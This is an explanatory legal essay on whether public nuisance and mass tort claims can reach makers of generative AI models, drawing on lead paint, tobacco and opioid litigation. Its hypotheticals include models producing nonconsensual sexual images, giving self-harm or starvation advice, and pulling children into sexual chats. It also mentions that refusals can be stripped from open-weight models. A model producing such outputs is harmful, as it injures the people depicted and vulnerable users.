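# Public nuisance and mass tort claims against the makers of generative AI models

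## Public nuisance, mass torts and what each requires

Public nuisance is an old claim in English and American law that lets a government sue to stop conduct that harms a whole community. A mass tort is a large body of individual injury claims over the same product or conduct, which courts handle together. Governments and injury lawyers in the United States have used the two, often side by side, against the makers of lead paint, cigarettes, opioids, guns and social media. They now bring these claims against companies that make generative AI models, which write text or produce pictures on request.

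If a company's model generates thousands of sexual images of real people without their consent, or tells thousands of users how to harm themselves, the state's attorney general could sue for public nuisance and ask a judge to make the company change the product and pay for the cleanup. A city or school district could try the same, citing what it has spent on police and counselors. A woman shown in one of the images, or the parents of a user who died, could sue for money for their own injury. The attorney general would not have to show that the model injured any particular person, but would have to persuade a court that the harm fell on a right belonging to the public. The parents would instead have to show that the model caused their child's death.

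### From blocked highways to section 821B

The oldest public nuisances were obstructions. In medieval England the Crown acted against people who encroached on royal land or blocked a road or river, and by the mid-1300s it could also act over a lime pit whose smoke troubled a whole town. The category then grew much broader. Leslie Kendrick's *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (2023), a history and defense of the doctrine, reproduces the jurist William Blackstone's 1769 list, which includes unlicensed stage plays, fireworks, eavesdroppers and solitary cottages on waste land.

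Public nuisance was at first a minor crime, and civil suits came later. In 1752 a man asked an English court to close a neighboring hospital where people went to catch smallpox on purpose, since one bout gave lifelong immunity. The court refused because a public nuisance was a matter for the attorney general. Later judges took the ruling to mean that the attorney general could sue on a citizen's behalf. Such suits soon displaced prosecution because an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) could end the danger, and because a polluting corporation was easier to sue than to prosecute.

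The two sides disagree about whether the old law of public nuisance covered harmful products, a question that matters to AI companies. *The Historical Development of Public Nuisance* (Worden, Foley and colleagues, 2024), a paper by product liability defense lawyers, describes a claim about land and waterways that has swollen into a "super tort". Kendrick points to a list from the 1660s that includes butchers, brewers and apothecaries who sold goods unfit for human consumption. The list shows that the old law covered sellers of bad goods, but it gives less support to a claim against the distant manufacturer of a lawful product that other people misuse, which is the issue in many modern disputes.

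American courts now mostly start from section 821B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law issued in 1979 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. The section defines a public nuisance as "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the ..." and does not require a crime. William Prosser, who was in charge of the draft, had wanted to limit public nuisance to crimes. Members who hoped to use the claim against polluters objected at the Institute's 1970 meeting, and Prosser resigned soon afterwards.

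Under section 821B, an interference can be unreasonable if the conduct significantly interferes with public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience, if a statute or regulation forbids it, or if it is continuing or has lasting effects and the defendant knows or has reason to know that it significantly affects the public right. An image generator could fall under any of these. Producing the images may be illegal in the state concerned, and a company that has received thousands of complaints will struggle to deny that it had reason to know of their effect.

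### The elements, and who may sue

In a 2004 case against gun makers, the Supreme Court of Illinois named four elements of public nuisance: a public right, unreasonable conduct, proximate causation (a link between conduct and harm close enough for the law to count) and control. Control means that the defendant had power over the thing that caused the harm, usually when the harm occurred. States differ on whether they require control.

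The requirement of a public right is the hardest to meet. A blocked highway interferes with a right that everyone shares. The Restatement's commentary contrasts such a right with each person's right not to be assaulted, defamed or negligently injured, which stays an individual right however many people hold it. Nonconsensual intimate images look at first like private wrongs to the people in them, even when there are thousands of images. A government therefore has to identify something further that the public has lost, such as safe schools or a public space that women can use without this kind of harassment. Kendrick would accommodate claims of this sort by asking whether a product puts the public at risk, rather than specific individuals.

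Many judges and scholars resist applying public nuisance to product makers. In 1993 a federal appeals court rejected a school district's nuisance claim against an asbestos manufacturer and warned that the doctrine could "devour in one gulp the entire law of tort". The American Law Institute took a similar position in its Restatement (Third) volume on economic harm, published in 2020, which leaves product makers out of its public nuisance section, calls the doctrine "an inapt vehicle" for such cases and assigns them to product liability. Kendrick concedes that most of the modern industry suits have failed. These suits have done far better in settlements than in court.

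A private person can sue for a public nuisance only by showing special injury, a rule that goes back to sixteenth-century England and now appears in section 821C. The harm must differ in kind from what the rest of the public suffered, so more of the same harm is not enough. A driver who hits an obstruction in the road at night and breaks a leg has a claim, but one who only has to take a longer route does not, because everyone else has to do the same. Section 821C applies this test to anyone seeking damages. Public officials can seek an order to end the nuisance without meeting it, as can people with standing to represent the general public in a citizen's suit or a class action.

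Governments bring nearly all the large public nuisance cases. A state attorney general sues *parens patriae*, on behalf of the state's people. Cities and counties also sue, generally over what the problem has cost their hospitals and police, and school districts have sued since the asbestos litigation of the 1980s and 1990s. State officials commonly add a claim under a state consumer protection law, which bars unfair or deceptive business practices. These laws often set a penalty for each violation, so the total can grow quickly when a product has millions of users.

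Governments that sue for public nuisance mainly want abatement, the remedy that ends the nuisance and cleans up its effects. A judge can order the defendant to stop, to change the product, or to pay into a fund that will repair the remaining harm, with the size of the fund based on the cost of repair. Damages, by contrast, cover money already spent or injuries already suffered. The distinction matters because English nuisance suits by the Crown belonged to courts of equity, which gave orders and did not award damages. Worden and colleagues treat that as the proper limit of a government's claim. Kendrick replies that some early American courts already let plaintiffs recover cleanup costs, and that modern courts have allowed damages for decades. A large abatement fund can cost a defendant as much as damages would, and critics consider it a form of damages.

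### Injury claims by the thousand

The individual plaintiffs in a mass tort usually rely on negligence and product liability. In negligence, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it, and caused an injury by doing so. Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. But it may not cover some harms from chatbots and fake images, because it imposes a duty to avoid purely emotional or economic harm only in narrow circumstances. A company that carelessly released a chatbot that drew a child into sexual conversations might not be liable if the child's only injury was distress. Ramakrishnan therefore wants courts to recognize a duty not to release models that act in ways that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a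 person did them.

A product liability claim requires a defective product. The defect can be a manufacturing flaw, an unreasonably dangerous design or inadequate warnings, and suits against model makers mostly concern design and warnings. To judge a design, courts either weigh its risks against its benefits, often by asking whether a safer feasible design existed, or ask whether it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Product liability appeals to plaintiffs because they can point to the product's behavior and spend less effort reconstructing what the company's engineers did wrong. But software may be a service rather than a product, and no state court had clearly settled the question when Ramakrishnan wrote. Product liability also generally requires a commercial sale or distribution, which excludes stolen models and many that companies give away.

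General causation is whether something can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it caused a particular person's harm. Courts developed these concepts largely in cases about drugs and chemicals. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) explains that exposure scientists estimate the dose, toxicologists study its effects in animals and cells, and epidemiologists compare groups of people, mostly in observational studies. If an illness strikes 30 in 100,000 exposed people and 10 in 100,000 others, the relative risk, *R*, is 3. If the groups are otherwise alike, the share of the exposed group's cases that would not have happened without the exposure is (*R* − 1)/*R*, or two thirds. At *R* = 2 the share is exactly half, so lawyers treat a relative risk above 2 as some evidence, though not conclusive, that the exposure more likely than not caused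 a given plaintiff's illness.

Little of this applies neatly to chatbots. Months of conversation have no obvious dose, the effects can't be tested on animals, and people may turn to chatbots because they are already in distress. Causation is easier to show for unlawful images, since proving that a model made a picture doesn't require epidemiology. The dispute is then over the role of the user who asked for the image.

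Mass injury claims seldom proceed as class actions, in which one or a few plaintiffs sue for everyone in their position and the result binds all who do not opt out. A judge must first certify the class, and in a suit for damages the questions common to the class must outweigh the individual ones. Injury claims usually fail this test because each plaintiff has a different exposure, medical history and set of other possible causes, and often a different state's law applies. In an early example, *Diamond v. General Motors* (1971), a Los Angeles resident sued carmakers and others over smog, as a public nuisance, on behalf of more than seven million people. The California Court of Appeal refused to certify the class and ended the case. It reasoned in part that nobody could practically plead particular damages for seven million people, and that regulating a lawful product was a job for the legislature.

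Instead, the suits stay separate but are coordinated before one judge, who handles them up to trial. Congress created the federal version, multidistrict litigation, in 1968. According to an article in The Federal Lawyer (2024), a panel of seven federal judges can send suits with "one or more common questions of fact" to a single court. California's state courts have a similar procedure. Federal multidistrict proceedings now account for well over half of all federal civil cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rule on Multidistrict Litigation’s First Steps Goes Into Effect* (2025). Under a rule that the Supreme Court of the United States (2025) adopted, in force since December 1, 2025, the judge should hold an early planning conference. The parties must normally report beforehand on, among other things, who should lead the plaintiffs' side and how and when each side will disclose the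 factual basis of its claims and defenses. These disclosures matter to defendants, who complain that weak claims go unnoticed among so many others.

The judge may then hold bellwether trials, trials of a few representative cases. *Bellwether Trials in MDL Proceedings* (Whitney, 2019), a guide for federal judges, presents them as one tool among many and unsuitable for some proceedings. The verdict normally binds only the parties to that trial, but it can inform the others. According to a bibliography by the IADC, an association of defense lawyers, Judge Eldon Fallon and two co-authors concluded in a 2008 article that carefully chosen bellwethers help the parties put a value on thousands of cases that may never reach trial. The value of this information depends on which cases are chosen, and the Rhode Center's *Bellwether Trials*, a Stanford guide, raises a due process concern about drawing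 conclusions about one plaintiff's claim from another's trial. Beisner, Miller and colleagues (2020), writing for a business lobby, object that Congress authorized the transfer of cases for pretrial work only. The cases are supposed to return to their original courts afterward, but few do. The litigation usually ends in a global settlement, a single agreement that closes all or nearly all the claims, for an amount that the bellwethers have helped to set.

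Class actions and coordinated proceedings are ways of handling claims. The claims themselves compare like this:

| Route | What the plaintiff must prove | What the plaintiff can win |
|---|---|---|
| Public nuisance, brought by a government | Unreasonable interference with a public right; causation; in some states, control | Abatement by order, fund or both; in some courts, damages |
| Public nuisance, brought by a private person | The same, plus special injury | Damages for that injury; an order ending the nuisance |
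| Negligence | Duty, breach, causation and a kind of injury that the duty covers | Damages |
| Product liability | A product, a defect in it, general and specific causation, injury | Damages |
| Consumer protection claim, brought by a state | An unfair or deceptive business practice | Penalties, often per violation; an order to stop |

### Where a model's maker can act

A generative model is a large set of numbers, called weights, together with a procedure for turning an input into an output. As Ramakrishnan describes, engineers building a text model start with roughly random weights. They feed in text, much of it from the internet, compare the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Further training makes the model follow instructions and refuse some of them. When a user types a request, software converts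 it into numbers, runs them through the weights and produces the answer a fragment at a time. Image generators are built differently but also compute a new picture from the request and the weights. Nobody at the company writes or approves each output, and nobody can determine it in advance by inspecting the weights.

The company's choices do affect how often a bad output appears and reaches anyone. It can keep certain material, such as sexual images, out of the training data and train the model to refuse. It can add filters that block a request or a finished output, and set access rules, such as checking a user's age before allowing some functions. It can also monitor use, suspend accounts and retrain the model when something goes wrong. None of these measures is completely reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute, as Ramakrishnan notes, reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities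 in every system it tested. But each measure could serve as the safer design that a product liability plaintiff needs, and a company that runs the model on its own servers still controls the product when the harm occurs, which a paint company did not. Once the maker of an open-weight model has published the weights, however, anyone with modest skill can remove the refusals, and the maker can neither monitor the copies nor recall them.

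### Five questions for every case

An earlier survey, RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, dates from August 2024, before families began suing chatbot makers over users' deaths. Ramakrishnan wrote it with two co-authors at RAND, a research organization. It gives about 20 of its 65 pages to negligence and product liability, and about two to public nuisance. Since then the suits have multiplied and governments have joined in, so nuisance needs the same scrutiny as the rest. Each litigation in the following sections, old or new, faces the same five questions:

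1. Did the harm fall on a public right, or on many separate private ones?
2. Did the defendant cause it, and did the defendant control what did the harm?
3. Does a user's own act, such as a crime committed with the product, break the link?
4. Does an immunity bar the claim, such as Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content?
5. What can the court order, and would the order stop the harm or only pay for it?

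## Lead paint makers in Rhode Island and California

Rhode Island's attorney general sued the makers of lead pigment in 1999. Santa Clara County, California, sued in 2000, and nine other cities and counties later joined it. Sherwin-Williams and NL Industries, the company behind Dutch Boy paint, lost at trial in both states. Rhode Island's highest court threw out the whole case in 2008. A California appeals court upheld the companies' liability in 2017, and the local governments settled two years later for $305 million. The evidence was much the same in both places, but the judges disagreed about what counts as a public right and whether a company can be liable for a nuisance it no longer controls.

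As late as the 1940s, house paint could be half lead. Paint on a wall or window frame eventually flakes and turns to dust, which small children get on their hands and swallow. Lead permanently damages the developing brain. The United States banned lead paint for homes in 1978, but the paint already on the walls stayed there, often under newer coats. Several companies had sold it over many decades, and by the time of the lawsuits nobody could tell which company's paint was on a given wall.

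### The Rhode Island verdict and its reversal

Rhode Island's complaint made ten claims against eight companies and their trade group, the Lead Industries Association. The first trial ended in a deadlocked jury. Before the second, the state permanently dropped its negligence, product liability and misrepresentation claims and relied on public nuisance. The trial judge asked the jurors whether the combined presence of lead pigment in buildings across the state was a public nuisance, and he excluded evidence about individual buildings. In February 2006, after a four-month trial, the jury found Sherwin-Williams, NL and Millennium Holdings liable, the first American jury to do so against pigment makers. The law firm Simpson Thacher reported an estimated cleanup cost of more than two billion dollars in *State of Rhode Island v. Lead Industries Association, Inc* (2008).

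In *State v. Lead Industries, Ass'n, Inc* (Williams, Flaherty and colleagues, 2008), the Rhode Island Supreme Court unanimously concluded that the trial judge should have dismissed the nuisance claim at the start. Lead in paint had poisoned at least 37,363 Rhode Island children between 1993 and 2004. The court did not doubt this harm, but held that the state could not allege any facts that would make it a public nuisance.

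One reason was that the companies had not interfered with a public right. The court reserved that term for indivisible resources shared by the whole public, such as air, water and public roads. In an example it took from the Restatement, pollution that deprives fifty or a hundred landowners of stream water for their land is not a public nuisance for that reason alone, but pollution that kills the fish in a navigable stream, so that nobody in the community can fish there, is a public nuisance. The number of people injured therefore does not turn private injuries into a public one. The court considered a child's right not to be poisoned at home an individual right, like the right not to be negligently injured. It also warned, borrowing from an Illinois case about guns, that a broader rule might make brewers answer for drunk drivers and phone makers for distracted ones.

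The other reason was that the companies had lost control of their pigment when they sold it, and Rhode Island is among the states that require control at the time of the damage. The court reasoned that abatement meant making the walls safe, which a landlord can do but a paint company has no power to do in someone else's building. A 2002 state law already required owners of older rental homes to correct lead hazards, and the court read it as the legislature's decision about who was responsible. Lead poisoning among children under six had fallen from 20.5 percent in 1995 to 5 percent in 2004, though that was still more than double the national rate. Because the court decided the case on these grounds, it did not rule on whether the companies had caused the harm.

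The argument about control is weaker than the argument about public rights, because a company that cannot enter a house can still pay for the paint to be removed. The court also told plaintiffs to bring product liability suits instead, but an earlier ruling of its own had made those very hard to win. In 1991 it had rejected market-share liability, which makes each manufacturer pay in proportion to its sales when nobody can tell whose product did the harm. A poisoned child's family would therefore have had to identify the maker of the paint on its own walls. Fidelma Fitzpatrick, one of the state's lawyers, argued in *Painting Over Long-Standing Precedent* (2010) that the court had misread nuisance law. Anthony Sebok defended the nuisance decision in *How and Why the Supreme Court of Rhode Island* (2008), praising the justices for "a rich and durable argument."

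The Supreme Court of New Jersey had already rejected a nearly identical claim by local governments in 2007, again because the makers did not control the paint. Its chief justice dissented, arguing that a company was liable if it had contributed to the nuisance. The same year, the Supreme Court of Missouri ruled against St. Louis because the city could not identify who had made the paint it wanted the companies to pay to remove.

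### Promotion and knowledge in place of control

The California case, *People v. ConAgra*, survived because an appeals court accepted a narrow version of the claim in 2006. Under that ruling, a company was liable if it had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger, but not merely for making the paint or failing to warn about it. The plaintiffs asked only for abatement, so a judge tried the case in 2013 without a jury. The companies in Rhode Island had gotten a jury partly because the state also demanded damages. The California judge found against Sherwin-Williams, NL and ConAgra, a food company that had inherited the liabilities of the paint maker W. P. Fuller through a series of mergers.

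When the case came back on appeal in 2017, the judges required proof that a company actually knew of the danger. They allowed this to be inferred if the evidence showed that the company must have known, not merely that it should have. The evidence was old and circumstantial, but there was a good deal of it. In 1900 Sherwin-Williams's in-house magazine had called white lead "a deadly cumulative poison" and described how it crumbles off painted surfaces. In 1910 a lawyer for practically all the country's paint manufacturers opposed a bill in a congressional committee that would have put a skull and crossbones on every container of white lead. In the 1930s the Lead Industries Association, to which all three companies belonged, told its members that children had been poisoned by chewing painted toys and cribs. The companies argued that nobody then understood how household dust poisons children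 or how small a dose can do it. The court thought it enough that they knew lead paint indoors put children at serious risk.

The judges were stricter about promotion. The plaintiffs had submitted hundreds of advertisements, and the court disregarded many of them because they recommended the paint only for exteriors, promoted a brand without naming a lead paint, or came from hardware stores and could not be traced to the manufacturer. The strongest remaining evidence was a 1929 picture book in which NL's Dutch Boy showed children how to paint their playroom with white lead. Fuller had told customers in a 1931 brochure to use its lead paint inside the house. The case against Sherwin-Williams was weaker and rested mostly on two newspaper advertisements from 1904 and the company's part in a trade association campaign between 1937 and 1941.

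A nuisance rule for products needs some way to limit the number of defendants, since countless people helped put lead on walls. Rhode Island requires control, so only someone who can end the danger now, usually the landlord, is liable. In California, liability can extend to anyone who created the nuisance or helped create it, whether or not they own the property or could fix it. That test alone would cover every painter and architect who ever specified lead paint, but California also requires that the defendant promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous. The court gave this requirement as its reason for not treating painters and architects as jointly responsible with the companies. The requirement also defeated a free speech defense. Advertising lead paint for a child's bedroom implied that it was safe there, so a company that knew otherwise was misleading its customers, and the First Amendment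 does not protect misleading advertisements.

The California judges disagreed with Rhode Island's about the public right. They said that the community has a collective interest in children's safety at home, and that housing is an essential community resource like water or electricity. This reasoning is the least convincing part of the opinion, because neighbors share a water supply but not each other's homes. But California law was also more favorable to the plaintiffs. Under its Civil Code, a public nuisance can affect a whole community or "any considerable number of persons," which comes closer than the Restatement to a test based on the number of people harmed. New Mexico has since drawn on the decision in its nuisance case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

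### Causation without knowing whose paint it was

The companies argued that they could not be liable unless the plaintiffs proved that their own paint was still on the walls. St. Louis had lost on this point. The California court rejected the argument because it based liability on the companies' promotion of lead paint for indoor use, and a family persuaded by that promotion might have bought any brand. The trade association's advertising named no manufacturer. The plaintiffs had to show that each company's promotion had increased the use of lead paint inside homes in the ten cities and counties, but they did not have to identify who made the paint in any particular home.

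California uses the substantial factor test, under which conduct can be a cause of harm even alongside other causes. Its contribution has to be more than "negligible or theoretical," but a very minor force is enough if it does some harm. Much of the proof came from the Lead Industries Association's own reports. From 1934 the association had pressed makers of lumber, windows and doors to recommend white lead, and in 1935 it reported that some manufacturers of lead-free paint had started adding lead. By 1939 its reports to members described two million instruction leaflets and 20 million labels for window frames and doors, the surfaces that rub together and make the most dangerous dust. The judges inferred that at least some people had followed the instructions. The reports are not strong evidence of how much difference the campaigns made, because a trade group has reason to exaggerate its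 success to the members who pay for them, but the test did not require plaintiffs to prove the size of the effect.

By the same reasoning, the court reversed the judgment for every home built after 1950, which cut the award by more than half. The plaintiffs had no proof that any of the three companies promoted lead paint for interiors after that year, and the court would not assume that old advertisements had kept influencing people's choice of paint for another thirty years. For older homes, it rejected the argument that painters, who chose the paint, and owners, who let it decay, had broken the chain of causation. The court reasoned that the painters and their customers had done what the companies urged them to do, and that neglect by later owners was only one more cause.

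The court also made each company liable for the entire cleanup. When several defendants cause a harm that nobody can reasonably divide, each owes all of it, and a defendant who wants to pay only a share has to prove what that share is. Only Sherwin-Williams claimed to have done so. Its statistician calculated that the company had supplied a tiny fraction of the lead used in California since 1894. But he counted only the lead that Sherwin-Williams produced itself between 1910 and 1947, and the company made lead paint until 1958. Most of the state's lead had also gone into things other than houses, so a company's share of the total tonnage didn't measure its share of the nuisance. The companies could still sue one another over who should pay what. The plaintiffs could collect from whichever company had the money, and if one of the three went bankrupt, the other two would have to cover its part.

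### The fund, from $1.15 billion to $305 million

In his amended judgment of March 2014, the trial judge ordered the three companies to pay $1.15 billion into an abatement fund within 60 days. The state's childhood lead poisoning agency was to run the fund, and the ten cities and counties would apply to it for grants. The money would pay for inspections, for educating residents, and for repairs where the paint was most dangerous, such as on windows and doors and wherever it was flaking. It would also cover contaminated soil and leaks that might loosen intact paint. The judge did not order the removal of all lead paint from the homes. After four years, the companies would get back whatever was left.

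The companies argued that the fund was damages under another name. The appeals court disagreed because the money could be used only to remove hazards that still existed. Neither the cities and counties nor homeowners could use it to recover what they had already spent. Any unspent money also had to be returned, whereas a plaintiff who wins damages keeps all of them. The court did object to having the state agency administer the fund. The administrator of such a fund acts as a receiver, a neutral party who pays out money under the judge's supervision, and nobody had shown that the agency was neutral or had agreed to do the job. The court sent the choice of administrator and the size of the fund back to the trial court.

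A new trial judge then cut the fund to $409 million, enough for homes built before 1951, according to Santa Clara County's *County of Santa Clara issues statement on U.S. Supreme Court denying review* (2018). When the plaintiffs announced a separate settlement with NL, they had calculated that the other two companies still owed $670 million. They based NL's payment on what it could afford because a larger demand might have pushed it into a long bankruptcy, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *CA Cities and Counties announce settlement agreement with NL Industries*.

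In July 2019 all three companies settled for $305 million, to be paid over six years starting with $75 million, and admitted no wrongdoing (Schneyer, 2019). The total was a little over a quarter of the original judgment and about three quarters of the reduced one. In exchange for accepting $104 million less than the reduced judgment, the governments got rid of the court's restrictions. Santa Clara County's *California Counties and Cities Announce Groundbreaking $305 Million Settlement* (2019) explains that they could now spend the money on newer homes, exterior paint and services for children who already had lead poisoning, with no deadline and no refund to the companies. Sherwin-Williams (2019) described the same agreement, also accurately, as one that "dissolves the residential lead paint abatement program" and greatly reduced what the plaintiffs recovered.

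The cities and counties split the money by the number of homes with lead paint in each. San Francisco received about $21 million, according to the San Francisco City Attorney (2019), or 6.9 percent. That matches its share of the homes built before about 1978 in the housing figures from the trial, some 317,000 of roughly 4.6 million. The original $1.15 billion came to about $250 for each of the 4.6 million homes, and the settlement comes to about $66. Neither sum would pay for new windows, so the programs have to pick out the worst homes. When the governments first sued, they wanted billions of dollars to clear the paint from hundreds of thousands of homes, according to Schneyer's *California settles decades-long lawsuit over lead paint, but outcome is bittersweet* (2019).

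### A generative model under the two tests

Rhode Island's control requirement would be little obstacle to a suit over a hosted model, which runs on its maker's computers. If such a model gave thousands of teenagers advice on how to starve themselves, the maker could add a filter the same day. A downloadable model is more like lead paint, because its maker doesn't control the copies people have already downloaded.

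Images are a less clear case. A user can save a fake nude of a classmate and post it somewhere else, and the maker then has no more control over that copy than Sherwin-Williams had over paint on a bedroom wall. A defendant would argue that the harm comes from the picture rather than the model. The state could reply that a factory has no control over smoke that has left its chimney, yet Rhode Island has long treated smoke as a nuisance. The judges in the lead paint case cited a greenhouse that gave off smoke continually. The comparison is good while the model keeps producing the pictures, but weaker for pictures already circulating. The judges also remarked that nuisances usually arise at a particular place and that all the state's earlier cases had concerned land, which a claim about a chatbot would not.

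In California, the maker's records would solve the evidence problem that took up so much of the lead case. A company that hosts a model can log each output with its time, account and model version. Prosecutors could count harmful outputs directly, whereas the lead plaintiffs had to infer effects from old leaflets, and they would be less likely to lose thirty years of the case for lack of evidence. Good records could also help the defendants. If several companies' models have produced fake nudes and each company can show how many came from its own, the harm is no longer indivisible, and each has a strong argument for paying only its share.

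Knowledge would often be easy to prove too, from user complaints and the company's own safety reports. But because the standard requires actual knowledge, a company that monitors its model closely can become liable for the harm it discovers, while one that avoids looking can say that it only should have known. Promotion may be harder to prove than knowledge. A company that advertised an image tool for undressing people in photographs would fit the California rule easily. One that advertised a general assistant would be more like NL when it promoted the Dutch Boy brand, in advertisements that the court disregarded. The plaintiffs' best answer is that the maker of a hosted model does more than sell a product, since its computers carry out every request, an argument that the courts in the lead cases did not have to consider.

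An abatement fund would also cover different things in a case against an AI company. Lead paint stays on walls until somebody removes it, so much remained to abate after the companies stopped selling it. Once an AI company has fixed its model, the remaining harm is mostly images still online and injuries people have already suffered. Paying to find and take down the images would match the fund that the California court approved. Paying to treat injured users looks more like compensation for past harm, which the court said a fund could not provide. The governments that sued the paint makers could spend money on poisoned children only because they settled.

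Whether the harm falls on a public right is still an open question. A conversation with a chatbot is private, like the paint in a child's bedroom, and a fake nude wrongs the person it shows. In 1999 Rhode Island pleaded that the pigment makers had interfered with its residents' health, safety, peace, comfort and convenience, and its highest court later held that this was not enough. The same claim about a chatbot would probably fail there too. California's code is more favorable to plaintiffs, because a nuisance can be public if it affects any considerable number of people, and it can be something indecent as well as something unhealthy. But the court there linked the public right in the paint case to housing, which almost everyone needs, and government lawyers suing an AI company would have to name something comparable. Schools are a plausible choice, because a district whose classes have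 been disrupted by fake nudes of its students can point to damage to a shared institution. A state that can show only that many individual users were injured would be making the argument that lost in Rhode Island.

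## Tobacco and opioid litigation

Mississippi sued the cigarette companies in May 1994, and its claims included public nuisance. Nearly every other state followed. By the end of 1998 the companies had agreed to pay more than $200 billion, but almost no judge had ruled on whether selling cigarettes could be a public nuisance. Two decades later, governments brought the same claim against the opioid industry. They again won settlements worth tens of billions of dollars, but some defendants went to trial and then appealed, and those defendants have mostly won.

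### Why smokers lost for forty years

Smokers and their families began suing tobacco companies in 1954. Over the next forty years they filed more than 800 claims and won two at trial, but appeals courts reversed both. According to Worden and colleagues, the companies avoided liability in the early cases because the harm seemed unforeseeable. After the Surgeon General warned the public in 1964 and every pack began carrying a warning in 1966, the companies could argue that smokers had chosen the risk.

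Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman who had smoked for about forty years, died of lung cancer in 1984. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000, the first award of its kind against a cigarette company. But the jurors put 80 percent of the blame on her, which under New Jersey law defeated the claim that the manufacturer, Liggett, had failed to warn her. An appeals court set the award aside in 1990. Two years later the Supreme Court held that the federal cigarette labeling law barred some of the family's claims but not others. The family dropped the case rather than retry it, after its lawyers had spent far more than $400,000 on it.

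The tobacco companies deliberately made these cases expensive by refusing to settle and contesting every point. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds boasted in a memo that the company had won by making the other side spend all its money. Each smoker also had to prove specific causation, meaning that smoking had caused their own illness. That was manageable for lung cancer, which is uncommon in people who never smoked. For heart disease, the companies could blame the plaintiff's diet, weight or family history.

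### The states claim their own costs

Mississippi's attorney general, Michael Moore, sued the tobacco companies to recover what the state had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, while the companies kept the profits. Because the state sought to recover its own costs, the companies could not blame it for choosing to smoke. Worden and colleagues note that the nuisance claim also did not require the state to prove a product defect or specific causation. Its lawyers could use statistics to estimate how much of the Medicaid bill came from smoking, without showing which patients' illnesses smoking had caused. In 1994, Florida rewrote its Medicaid law to allow this kind of proof.

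Forty more complaints followed within three years. The companies answered that the states had collected cigarette taxes all along, and that smokers who died early had saved them money on pensions and nursing homes. This was an awkward argument to make to a jury. The states could also afford long litigation, and Minnesota's lawyers obtained some 35 million pages of internal documents, many of them damaging. In June 1997 the companies and a group of attorneys general announced a national deal worth $368.5 billion. It needed an act of Congress, partly because it would have limited future lawsuits. The bill died in the Senate a year later, and the states then settled without Congress.

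### The Master Settlement Agreement

The four largest cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998 with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years, with annual payments continuing for as long as they sell cigarettes. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled separately for about $40 billion. Worden and colleagues give the combined total as $246 billion. In return, the states gave up their claims for past and future smoking-related health costs, but individual smokers kept their own claims.

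The payments work like a tax on cigarettes. Each year's payment starts from a fixed base, $9 billion since 2018, which is adjusted up for inflation, by at least 3 percent a year, and down as cigarette shipments fall below their 1997 level. The companies divide the total by current market share, so past conduct has no effect on what each one owes. The largest companies raised the wholesale price by 45 cents a pack on the day of the signing, which passed much of the cost to smokers. The formula also gave the states a financial interest in cigarette sales, and several borrowed against the future payments. The agreement did not require the states to spend the money on health, and most spent only a small part of it on preventing smoking.

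The companies also agreed not to target young people in their marketing, and they gave up cartoon characters, billboards, advertisements on buses and trains, branded merchandise and paid placement in films. They closed the industry's lobbying and research bodies, published their litigation documents and paid for a foundation that runs antismoking campaigns. A court might not have been able to order all of this, because the First Amendment protects much truthful advertising. Companies can give up that protection by contract, so a settlement can include limits that a court could not impose.

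Companies that stayed out of the deal could undercut the ones that were paying. The agreement therefore called for each state to pass a statute making nonparticipants put a set sum per cigarette into escrow for 25 years, as security for any future judgment against them. A state that did not enforce its statute diligently risked a cut in its own payments if the participating companies lost enough market share. Dozens of smaller manufacturers joined.

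Like the tobacco settlement, a settlement with the largest AI companies would leave out some makers, and escrow would probably not solve that problem. The nonparticipants would include the makers of open-weight models that people can download for free and run at home, so a state would have no sale on which to charge a deposit.

The tobacco litigation is a precedent for settling but offers very little guidance on nuisance law. The only ruling on the nuisance theory came in 1997, when a federal judge in Texas dismissed the claim because the state's nuisance statute covered the use of a place for listed activities such as gambling and prostitution. Worden and colleagues, who defend companies in such cases, accept that the untested nuisance theory could have helped bring about the settlement, but so could the cost of fighting the states' more ordinary claims. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that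 could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, likens the suits against chatbot makers to the states' campaign of the 1990s. The comparison is fair with respect to bargaining, because a company facing forty attorneys general has strong reasons to settle however a court would rule, but it gives a judge no reason to hold that a chatbot is a public nuisance.

### How opioids reached Huntington

The opioid suits copied the tobacco model, but local governments were much more involved. Thousands of cities, counties, tribes and hospitals sued manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies over an epidemic that began with prescription painkillers. In 2017 the federal panel on multidistrict litigation sent the federal cases to one judge in Cleveland, Ohio.

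Every company that handles opioids must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Manufacturers sell to distributors, which ship to pharmacies, which fill doctors' prescriptions. Judge Barbara Keenan (2025) described the distributors' role for a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation*. Three companies, AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson, handle about 90 percent of the country's opioid distribution. Federal rules require each of them to run a system that detects suspicious orders, meaning orders that are unusual in size or frequency or that depart substantially from the normal pattern. The distributor must report such an order to the DEA and may ship the drugs only if it has investigated and found that they are unlikely to reach the illegal market.

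The companies turned this duty into monthly limits. AmerisourceBergen set a pharmacy's limit at three times its average order over the previous four months. Cardinal used four times the average for pharmacies of similar size, and McKesson applied a multiplier to the pharmacy's own past purchases. The companies held any order that hit the limit until an employee decided whether it was suspicious. The DEA saw these systems and did not object, but it never endorsed a formula. If AmerisourceBergen updated its limit every month, a pharmacy could raise its orders by half each month without ever reaching it, and after a year would be ordering about 130 times as much.

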